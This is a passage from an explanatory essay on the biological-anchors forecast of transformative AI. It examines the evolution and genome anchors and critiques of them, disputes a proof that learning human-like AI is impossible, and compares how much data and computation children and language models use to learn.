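The same rough method gives a date in the late 2020s for the lifetime median, the mid-2030s for the short-horizon median and the 2060s for the long-horizon median. These dates aren't Cotra's own, and the method treats her limits as sudden stops, whereas her curves flatten gradually. But the dates show how much the forecast depends on the horizon, H. Lengthening it from half a minute to a year delays the date by more than 25 years, even with the same estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

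For each year, Cotra calculates the probability that the affordable compute would be enough under each anchor, then averages these probabilities using her weights. She doesn't calculate a separate date for each anchor. If even the compute in the evolution anchor would be too little, she assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century.

According to Epoch AI, the resulting probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It reached 10% in 2031, and the median was 2052. Alexander reports the same years in *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay on the forecast. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

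She thought the model probably overstated the chance of a very early arrival, because it left out unexpected obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it understated the chance of arrival by later dates, because over several decades researchers would probably find routes other than scaling up 2020 methods. Affordable compute and especially algorithms later improved faster than she had assumed.

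She had spent most of her effort on the training requirements for 2020, and much less on the trends in prices, budgets and algorithms. This was understandable, because the requirements were uncertain by many orders of magnitude, but the trends compound every year. If the medium-horizon requirement halved every year instead of every two years, with everything else unchanged, it would reach its lower limit of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP around 2030 instead of 2040. The gap would then close only a year or two before 2045, because the requirement could not fall any further. A faster rate makes a much bigger difference if the limit is also lower.

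### The penalty for being worse than nature

Six years after Cotra's draft, David Schneider-Joseph objected to the penalty she had applied to machines. Alexander quotes the objection, which he says he hadn't heard before, in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra's reference points included dialysis machines, which are much less efficient than kidneys; solar panels, which are more efficient than leaves; and the energy efficiency of the V100 chip. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine-learning algorithms in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

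Cotra estimates the compute needed for training with 2020 algorithms, then reduces it as algorithms improve. If the penalty would have been the same in 2000 or 2040, there's no particular reason to start the reductions in 2020. At her rate of one halving every two years, starting ten years earlier would make the requirement 32 times lower by 2020.

The V100 comparison would have come out differently with a processor from 2000, which managed perhaps a thousandth as many operations per watt. That difference does little to justify the penalty, though. Better chips make each operation cheaper, which Cotra already counts under hardware prices, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of operations a network needs to do the same job.

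Schneider-Joseph estimates the penalty at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, plus or minus one. But Cotra's training formula uses a central value only one order of magnitude above her brain estimate, so the objection affects the result less than his figure suggests. Without this tenfold penalty, F and P would both be ten times lower and the number of data points 6.3 times lower, making the training cost about 63 times lower. In the rough calculation above, this moves the medium-horizon date from the mid-2040s to about 2038.

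The objection also applies to some parts of her estimate more than others. A large part of her case for the thousandfold increase in the lifetime anchor is the amount of experience that GPT-3 and AlphaStar needed, which does depend on the AI of the time. She also checked the model against the abilities of existing systems. It implied that the AI of 2020 should be substantially less capable than a mouse and only somewhat more capable than a bee, which she thought wasn't obviously wrong. This check also depends on the state of AI in 2020, although comparing a language model with a bee leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

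Schneider-Joseph's point is a good reason to distrust the factor of ten, but it doesn't show that it was too high. The networks of 2020 might have been a hundred times less efficient than the brain, or more efficient at some tasks and very poor at others. A better estimate would have compared networks with animals or people on the same tasks and repeated the comparison as the networks improved.

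## Should evolution count as training, and could the cost be out of reach?

A newborn brain already has structure. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error, so it must inherit most of the necessary wiring. Human babies can do much less, but they too are born with distinct brain regions, specialised cell types and many connections. Evolution produced this structure, and the lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out whatever computation that took.

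How much this matters depends on whether evolution more closely resembles training or the work of engineers who choose a network's design and learning rule before training begins. If it resembles training, natural selection did most of the learning over hundreds of millions of years and a child only completes it. A developer has to perform the FLOP that training requires, but can invent a good design or copy somebody else's.

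### Adding up every nervous system

Cotra's evolution anchor treats the whole process as training. She multiplies three rough figures:

- Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- About 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time.
- The average animal performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s, her guess for a nematode, a tiny worm.

The total is 10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP. Alexander gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP for this anchor in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but that number matches a separate estimate that the researcher Ege Erdil based on the Earth's energy supply.

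Worms dominate the sum because there are so many of them. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so 10⁴ FLOP/s allows each synapse roughly one operation a second. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today run from 10²⁰ to 10²², and at the middle of that range they together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP every second. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, together perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP every second, nearly as much. But people have existed for a tiny part of the 600 million years, and for most of that time there were few of them. If 100 billion people had each lived for a billion seconds, their brains would have performed 10³⁵ FLOP, a millionth of the total.

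Some critics find this absurd. Humans don't descend from today's nematodes, and the firing of one worm's neurons as it looked for bacteria didn't affect how human intelligence evolved. The estimate would also double if the Earth had room for twice as many worms, although intelligence would be no harder to evolve.

Cotra would accept much of this, because she uses the anchor mainly as a soft upper bound. Populations grew as large as their surroundings allowed, probably far larger than a search for intelligence needed. Natural selection was also noisy, since an animal with a slightly better brain could still starve or be eaten, while engineers could test directly for the ability they want. If most of the worms contributed nothing, a well-designed search should need much less than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

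She adds that AlphaStar's training used less compute than a second of evolution. If it had gained ability per FLOP at evolution's rate, it would have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt make a similar comparison with GPT-4, whose training used about as much compute as two seconds of evolution, and treat it as a reason to distrust the anchor. Both conclusions seem fair, because the comparison shows that evolution produced very little ability per FLOP. That makes 10⁴¹ FLOP a poor estimate of the compute training would need and a more believable upper limit.

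Cotra still leaves the anchor's median at 10⁴¹. She says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and calls leaving it there an easy fudge to make up for omissions such as the precursors of neurons. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because he thinks evolutionary algorithms are inefficient.

### Is the ceiling high enough?

A ceiling is only useful if it includes everything evolution needed. Animals evolved by interacting with a world, so a developer rerunning evolution would have to simulate that world too. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several attempts to estimate the extra computation. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested two existing simulations as guides. A computer good enough to play the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and one that ran a detailed model of the atmosphere performed about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.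 Running either for 10¹⁶ seconds would add at most 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹.

A blogger who writes as "meanderingmoose" argued that a true upper bound would require simulating life molecule by molecule:

10¹⁰ people × 10²⁸ atoms each × 10⁶ for other life and the environment × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

This assumes just one FLOP per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is much too low.

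The right level of detail presumably lies between that of a video game and a simulation of every atom. Carlsmith's argument about neurons applies here, since a simulation can leave out whatever doesn't change the result, but nobody knows which details the evolution of intelligence depended on. Ahuja and Schmidt considered including only what human senses can detect, and noticed that this would omit the microbes that shaped human evolution. They gave up after about 15 hours of looking for the coarsest world in which intelligence might still evolve. An estimate based on such a world would be a guess about how little engineers could simulate and still produce intelligence, and they point out that it would no longer measure what evolution actually used.

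Erdil's approach avoids these details by starting with energy. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. At the temperature of outer space, about 3 degrees above absolute zero, Landauer's principle allows one bit erasure for every 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, or about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. He then makes four reductions:

- 100 to 1,000 times, because one FLOP probably takes many erasures
- 10,000 to 100,000 times, because physical systems operate far from the limit
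- 100 to 1,000 times, because most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution
- 100 times, because the Earth's surface is about 100 times hotter than space

This leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human body, assuming that the average joule reaching the Earth did less computation than the average joule a person uses. This gave them an upper bound of about 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP (their text also gives 1.79 × 10⁴⁰) and a best guess of 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP. Using the brain's efficiency instead raised the upper bound to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

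| What the estimate covers | Source | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of all nervous systems | Cotra | 10⁴¹ |
| Adding a simulated atmosphere | Sempere | 10⁴¹ (almost unchanged) |
| Every atom of every living thing | meanderingmoose | 10⁶⁰ |
| The Earth's energy, starting from the physical limit | Erdil | 10⁴⁵ |
| The Earth's energy, at the human body's efficiency | Ahuja and Schmidt | up to 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ |

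The agreement between the first and last rows is weaker support than it looks. A body uses about 100 watts, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10¹³ FLOP for each joule the body uses. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget would be enough for 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. The published bound is more than two million times lower, so it must depend heavily on further assumptions about how much of the energy could have gone into computation.

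We also can't settle the question about the environment with an energy estimate, because simulating a storm may take far more energy than the storm itself. The Earth's energy might therefore not be enough to run a simulation of the Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt call the conversion of evolution into FLOP "weird" and doubt that FLOP are a suitable measure of what it took to evolve intelligence.

### What fits in a genome

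If evolution was a long training run, very little of the result reaches a newborn. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes.

A full list of the brain's connections would be roughly 600,000 times the size of the human genome. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so naming the target of each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, without recording the strength of any synapse. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and 7,500 synapses, so its list would fit in about 8 kilobytes, and its genome could hold thousands of such lists.

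In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this constraint the "genomic bottleneck". A large brain's genome can't list every connection, so it has to encode rules for growing them, such as which types of cell should connect to which. The same rules can apply millions of times across the brain. Zador argued that animal behaviour comes mostly from this inherited wiring, which also lets animals learn quickly, and less from clever learning during their lives. In his view, training an artificial network corresponds partly to evolution and partly to learning within a lifetime.

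The genomic bottleneck is strong evidence against the version of the training analogy in which evolution sets the strengths of the brain's synapses. A company can copy all of a trained model's parameters into the next model, but parents can't pass on 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths to their children. Most of those strengths have to come from growth, chance and experience.

However, the size of the genome doesn't show how useful its contents are or how hard they were to find. A learning rule that fits in a few kilobytes could save a machine an enormous amount of training. Such a short rule could still be hard to find, just as someone who doesn't know a safe's combination may have to try a million possibilities, even though the combination is only a few digits long.

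Cotra's genome anchor, with one parameter for each byte of the genome, is a compromise between these considerations. That is about 400,000 times fewer parameters than in her brain-sized network, though the model still performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Its horizon averages about five years. With the central values of her formula, the calculation is:

- Data points: 1,700 × (7.5 × 10⁸)⁰·⁸ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰
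- Training compute: 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds × 2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

As with her other anchors, the median is lower than this product, at about 3 × 10³³.

She doubts that researchers could build such a model soon. It would perform more than 10 million FLOP per parameter each second, whereas her ordinary network performs about 30. Designers would need to know a great deal about how the brain works to replace a million parameters with one, but not to use an ordinary network. If such a replacement were easy, they would probably have made it already to save money. Even if somebody found a suitable compact design, standard gradient-based training might be unable to search it effectively.

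Cotra prefers a reading of the anchor in which a developer trains an ordinary large network mostly on short tasks, and the genome's size indicates how many long lessons it also needs. But her video game example makes her doubt this reading too. Mice and humans have genomes of essentially the same size, so a model that learns new games as quickly as a person would need about 7.5 × 10⁸ one-hour lessons. At 10¹¹ FLOP per second of play, these would take 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $2.7 million in 2020 (she gives $2.25 million), far less than her $200 million for an ordinary network. Yet researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn new skills this quickly.

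This is decent evidence that the methods of 2020 couldn't exploit such a shortcut, though those researchers may have lacked something other than compute. A more basic problem is that the mouse and human genomes are the same size. If the same number of bytes can describe either brain, that number isn't a good measure of how much there is to learn. Cotra also doesn't adjust for how much of the genome concerns the brain.

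### Did Earth get lucky?

So far the argument has rested on the assumption that evolution's success on Earth shows roughly how much computation it takes to produce intelligence. In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the objection that any being that asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

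Suppose only one in a million planets like the Earth produces intelligent life. All observers live on the planets where it arose, so they can't tell from their own past how many other planets failed. A developer who reran the Earth's history would probably fail too. Success might take a million attempts, which would raise the expected compute from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

One reply draws on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar abilities. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had a fairly simple nervous system. Octopuses became good at solving problems, and crows, on another branch, learned to make and use tools. Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses and crows were clever, so the selection effect doesn't explain these animals' intelligence. Their intelligence suggests that evolution can produce considerable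 intelligence from simple nervous systems without extraordinary luck.

All these animals inherited neurons, so the evidence can't show that the first neurons were likely to evolve. No other living lineage has developed anything like human language or science, so those last steps could still have been a fluke. The uncertainty about neurons matters less to a developer, who can start with a working artificial network.

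Another reply is based on timing. If intelligence required several very unlikely steps, then on the rare planets where all of them happened in time, they would tend to be spread fairly evenly through the planet's history. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil uses a model by the economist Robin Hanson to put the last such step at about 300 million years ago. Erdil argues that the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the last 10 million years. If so, the unlikely steps came before them and no correction is needed.

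But the spacing is even only on average. If the average gap was 300 million years, about 3% of gaps would be shorter than 10 million years. The octopuses and crows also make it doubtful that all the relevant abilities are so recent.

Erdil estimates that any correction needed would be at most a factor of a million, although in Hanson's middle scenario only one civilisation spreads through space for every 10²⁰ planets. The factor can be much smaller than 10²⁰ because running many separate searches and keeping the best uses computation inefficiently. One search that runs somewhat longer may do just as well.

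Philosophers also disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Some think that existing at all is evidence for theories with many observers, and therefore for theories on which intelligence evolves easily. If they are right, the objection mostly disappears. Others reject this reasoning and have to rely on evidence from convergence and timing. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection can be answered either fully or moderately well, depending on which side is right. The objection is a good reason not to treat 10⁴¹ FLOP as a firm ceiling, but the independent evolution of clever animals makes it hard to justify raising the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

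### A proof that learning can't work?

Cotra puts the chance that even the evolution anchor is too low at 10%. She thinks someone could defend 25%, but she doesn't see how anyone could defend 50%. The anchor could be too low if training keeps getting stuck on poor solutions, however much computation a developer uses.

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger claim. They say they have proved that no practical method can produce human-like AI by learning from data, now or in the future.

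"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has as many perfect examples as she wants of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. The paper grants that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. The program has to fit in limited memory.

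The standard for success is very low. The program only has to choose a human-like behaviour more often than chance by at least 1/nᵈ, where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation and d is some fixed number. She only has to find such a program some of the time. For example, if one of two possible behaviours is human-like, n is 100 and d is 2, a program that chooses correctly 50.01% of the time is good enough.

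van Rooij and colleagues call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps when n is 100. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, and each additional bit doubles the time.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples labelled 0 or 1 and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Encryption shows why this might be hard. Labels produced with a secret key can look completely random, even though a short program that contains the key would predict them all. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the puzzle is intractable, meaning that an efficient solution would also efficiently solve a huge class of problems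 that almost all experts believe have no efficient solution.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has an efficient learning method that always meets her low standard.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give her method the examples, as if they were human situations and behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the best program.
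4. If that program beats chance, a good short program exists. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. The method has therefore solved the puzzle efficiently, which Hirahara's result rules out. So no such method exists.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems will fail to capture human behaviour even approximately, and that any apparent likeness will disappear under rigorous testing. They apply this to single abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to the whole mind. Building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a practical way of making the pieces and joining them would be a practical way of making the whole.

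Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might work very well on human behaviour and fail on encrypted labels, but that failure wouldn't matter because human behaviour rarely resembles encrypted data.

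He illustrates this by replacing "human behaviour" with "the categories of photographs in ImageNet". None of the mathematics changes, so the same proof would show that a machine can't learn to classify those photographs, though machines have done so since 2012. It would also show that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

If the proof is read as being about arbitrary data from the start, it works, but it shows only that some patterns are impractical to learn, which Guerzhoy notes has been well known since the 1980s. He compares the mistake to saying that a particular logic puzzle is hard because puzzles of that type can be hard, when some have a special structure that makes them easy.

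The same gap undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make the result a lower bound on the real difficulty. Perfect data and a low standard make her task easier than an actual engineer's, but having to cope with every possible source of data could make it far harder.

Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour might include patterns as hard to learn as a cipher. But learning may be much easier if the data include the written working, and without it the task becomes unnatural, like predicting coded messages without ever seeing the code book. People also mostly use algorithms that are already written down. A successful repair would have to describe human behaviour mathematically, and probably also show that no learner has built-in tendencies suited to that behaviour. Image networks,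 for example, learn efficiently partly because their design suits natural images.

Children's learning is another problem for the proof. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then one method available to Dr. Ingenia is a program that copies a newborn's brain. Children learn to behave like people from a few years of experience, so the copy should be able to as well. The comparison is imperfect because children act on the world instead of only receiving examples, but for the proof to hold, that difference would have to make a possible task impossible.

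Language models are also evidence against applying the theorem to people. Predicting the next word that a person wrote is a small part of human behaviour, and models do it far better than chance. The theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complicated, so success at any particular size doesn't refute it. But for the same reason, the theorem can't show that situations of the size people face are out of reach. It also gives no figure in FLOP, so we can't use it to tell whether training would take 10³⁰ or 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

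In a 2026 article that Radboud University publicised, van Rooij and Guest again describe AI systems as decoys that can't realistically approximate the full range of human thinking, and cite the 2024 paper as support. They are still right that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees. He claims only that the proof doesn't rule out a machine learning human behaviour efficiently, not that he has shown it can be done.

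## Why does a machine need more data than a child but less time?

Most children speak fluently by the time they start school, after hearing perhaps a few tens of millions of words. Language models train on trillions of words but finish in weeks or months. A total in FLOP doesn't show either difference, because the same amount of computation can be done on a lot of data or a little, and over days or decades.

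### How large is the data gap?

By the start of adolescence, a child in the United States has typically heard fewer than 100 million words, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 25 trillion words, or around 250,000 times the child's total. A person reading four words a second without a break would take almost 200,000 years to read them all.

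Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a slightly smaller figure for Beam, 23.8 trillion tokens, which makes the ratio about 180,000. Only 13.7 trillion of those tokens were unique, but children also hear the same things repeatedly.

These ratios exaggerate how badly machines learn, because V4-Pro also learned to write code and answer questions on subjects no twelve-year-old has studied. A fairer test would be to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and measure what it can do.

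### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge has run this test every year since 2023. Researchers train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track, and can choose the text themselves. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited repetition by letting a model in the main track process at most a billion words, which usually means ten passes over the same text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the limit: children don't experience everything hundreds of times, and unlimited repetition favoured teams with more computers. In 2026 the organisers added a track for models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese, with a combined limit of 100 million words.

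One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Wilcox and colleagues report that some of the best models from the first challenge scored only a few percentage points below people on tests of grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard in early May, well before the competition closed.

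This is a remarkable amount of grammar to learn from so little text. But the models are much weaker elsewhere:

- They fall short of people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, even after extra training on those tasks.
- They can't reliably pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Earlier research found that the internal machinery for this develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.
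- They are far behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant.

Progress has also been uneven. In the 2025 main track, the winner on language tasks averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 averaged by one of the organisers' baselines, which was built on the previous year's winning design. The winner scored only 12.6 on a separate measure of human likeness, which compares models with people in ways such as how long readers spend on each word. The measure also compares the order in which models and children learn words, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

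It's also doubtful how closely the training resembles a child's experience. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, point out that the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used no child-directed speech, and that an infant doesn't get ten passes over every sentence. They find that models trained on realistic child data generally don't reach human level on grammar. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, departed further from a child's experience by having a large language model summarise and translate the training text. This helped them beat their baseline by 11 points and rank first in the multilingual track when they submitted. The 100 million words therefore carried some benefit from a model trained on far more.

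### Learning words from a head camera

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used much more realistic data in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). A boy in Australia wore a head-mounted camera for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of his waking hours in that period, which gave them 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

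The network learned which frames and utterances belonged together. It turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers, and training made the lists more alike if the two had occurred at the same moment and less alike if they hadn't. If someone said "ball" in many different scenes, the thing that appeared most consistently in those frames was likely to be a ball.

The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures from the boy's recordings. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored 66.7%. When the researchers shuffled the network's training data so that words no longer matched scenes, its score fell to about chance.

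The result is good evidence that a fairly general learning method can connect common nouns to objects using a small part of one child's experience. The network had an easier task than the boy, though, because it received transcripts, while he had to find the words in a stream of sound. It also did much worse, at about 35% accuracy, on pictures of isolated objects from outside the recordings. Connecting nouns to objects is only a small part of knowing a language, and the experiment didn't test whether the network could form sentences.

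### What might give children the advantage?

Children may inherit something that models have to learn. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the sentences a child hears fit many possible grammars, and that children reliably learn the right one because they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. BabyLM models have no such constraints built in, so their success weakens the claim that learning grammar requires them. Wilcox and colleagues note that this success shows what a learner can do but doesn't establish how children learn. The size of the genome limits how much detailed wiring a child could inherit, but it leaves plenty of room for a bias that helps with learning.

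A bias can also come from earlier training. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes a BabyLM entry trained first on structured data and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. If the earlier training greatly reduced the amount of language data needed, evolution might have done something similar for children.

The evidence that children need less data because their senses are richer is fairly weak. On this explanation, a child learns "cup" more easily because they can often see, hold and drop one while hearing the word. Choshen and colleagues report that none of the BabyLM entries trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baselines. The methods may be at fault, because combining pictures with text is hard in small models, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for holding a cup. Children born blind are a more serious problem for the explanation,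 because they miss an enormous amount of sensory data and still learn to speak and reason well.

Children also choose what to look at and ask about. Imagine a reader who wants to find one event in a 1,000-page book and can ask of any page whether the event comes before or after it. Asking about the middle page of those remaining halves the number left, so ten questions are enough. Ten questions about random pages would leave about 170 pages to search on average. A learner that chooses its questions well can therefore need much less data, even if it uses each answer in the same way.

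BabyLM offers some support for this. Arranging texts by hand from easy to hard hasn't consistently helped, according to Bazin and colleagues, but basing the model's training on its own performance has had a substantial effect. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track, for example, focused training on the words that were hardest for it to predict. However, entries that learned by interacting with a teacher model didn't beat those trained on text alone. No BabyLM entry has chosen its own experiences as freely as a toddler does.

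Replay during rest and sleep may also let a child learn more than once from the same event. This would resemble training a model several times on the same text, which improved BabyLM scores before the organisers limited the number of passes. Replay could explain part of the gap in data, but the models already get ten passes.

The brain's unknown learning rule is the hardest explanation to test. Some of the advantage people attribute to the rule may come from something simpler, such as how much computation the brain does on each experience.

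### Bytes in and bits out

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that children don't really learn from little data. In talks since 2024 he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the two optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At three bytes a token, V4-Pro's training text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. By this measure the child has received slightly more data than the model. An earlier version of LeCun's estimate used a rate of ten bytes a second per fibre, which would give the child more than ten times as much data as the model.

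In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister get similar numbers for other skills. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, 100 million times as much as behaviour carries.

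LeCun's estimate measures the capacity of the nerves that carry signals into the brain, while Zheng and Meister's measures how many alternatives a person's actions distinguish. A driver may receive megabytes of visual data every second and use them to decide whether to turn slightly left or right. Both estimates can be correct, but neither measures how much the driver learns.

LeCun's count probably overstates how much there is to learn, because each moment of vision looks much like the one before it. Text is far less repetitive, so a byte of it usually contains more that is new. But 10 bits a second would be too low a limit on learning, because a child can learn what faces look like, or how cloth moves, from visual input that never affects a decision at the time. The amount of useful data in a childhood probably lies in the enormous range between the two estimates.

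### Can computation replace data?

A child's brain also has a lot of computation to spend on each word. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in twelve years. Training a network takes about 6 FLOP per token for each parameter in use, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token. One of the BabyLM baselines has 120 million parameters and trained on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. The totals are roughly:

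| Learner | Words, not counting repeated passes | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Child of twelve | Under 10⁸ | 4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| BabyLM baseline | 10⁸ | 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 10²⁵ FLOP |

V4-Pro trained on 250,000 times as many words as the child but used only about 25 times as much computation. The child's brain therefore performed about 10,000 times as many FLOP per word. Most of that computation went on seeing, moving and other tasks besides processing words, and Carlsmith's range for the brain would allow any ratio from 100 to a million. Still, people may need less data partly because they do more computation on each word. The BabyLM baseline had about as many words as the child but less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation, so it is less surprising that the model falls short.

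Developers had little reason to save data while the internet kept supplying more of it, but that is changing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues limited the training data to 200 million tokens and asked how good a model could get with unlimited computation. Making the model bigger and repeating the text eventually made it memorise the text instead of learning general patterns. They prevented this by pulling the parameters towards zero about 30 times as strongly as usual, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that ordinary training would need about five times as much data to match the best result this approach could reach.

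Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found another way to make up for limited data with more computation in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025). A standard language model always predicts the next word, so every pass over a sentence trains it on the same predictions. A diffusion language model fills in words hidden at random, so the predictions change from pass to pass. The team found that diffusion models could keep benefiting from repeated text for around 100 passes, compared with about four for standard models.

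*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses BabyLM to study the same trade-off between data and computation, because the challenge's rules limit words but not FLOP. More computation was associated with better results in 2024, but after the challenge limited how often models could repeat the data, Charpentier and colleagues found a positive relationship only among the interactive entries. Extra computation seems to help only when the training method can make good use of it.

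These studies are good evidence that the data gap can be narrowed. A fivefold saving is small compared with a ratio of 250,000, but it came from ordinary backpropagation, without a new theory of how children learn. It is unclear whether such savings will continue, or whether they apply to reasoning as well as to predicting text.

### A lifetime of computation in about a day

Reflection AI used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the reinforcement learning stage of Beam's training, in which the model attempted tasks and learned from the results. Each chip is rated at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, and Meta reported using 38 to 43% of the rated speed when it trained Llama 3. If a cluster the size of Reflection AI's managed 40%, its speed would be:

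10,500 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

A machine running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would take 10⁵ seconds, or a little over a day, to perform the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra estimates for a human lifetime. A person takes a billion seconds. The low and high ends of Carlsmith's range for the brain give machine times of 17 minutes and nearly four months, both far shorter than a childhood.

The calculation gives the time needed for the arithmetic alone. It assumes that developers know what to train and that they can divide the work among all the chips.

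### Merging what many copies learn

The usual way to divide the work is to put copies of the same model on different groups of chips. In the first section's toy network, one example raised a parameter from 0.5 by 0.048. If a second copy, processing another example at the same time, computes a decrease of 0.012, the copies average the two changes and both raise the parameter by 0.018, to 0.518. They remain identical, and each now reflects both examples although it processed only one. With a thousand copies, a single step can use a thousand times as many examples.

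Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that each copy in this exchange has to receive nearly two numbers per parameter at every step. For a model the size of Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, that is about a trillion numbers per step.

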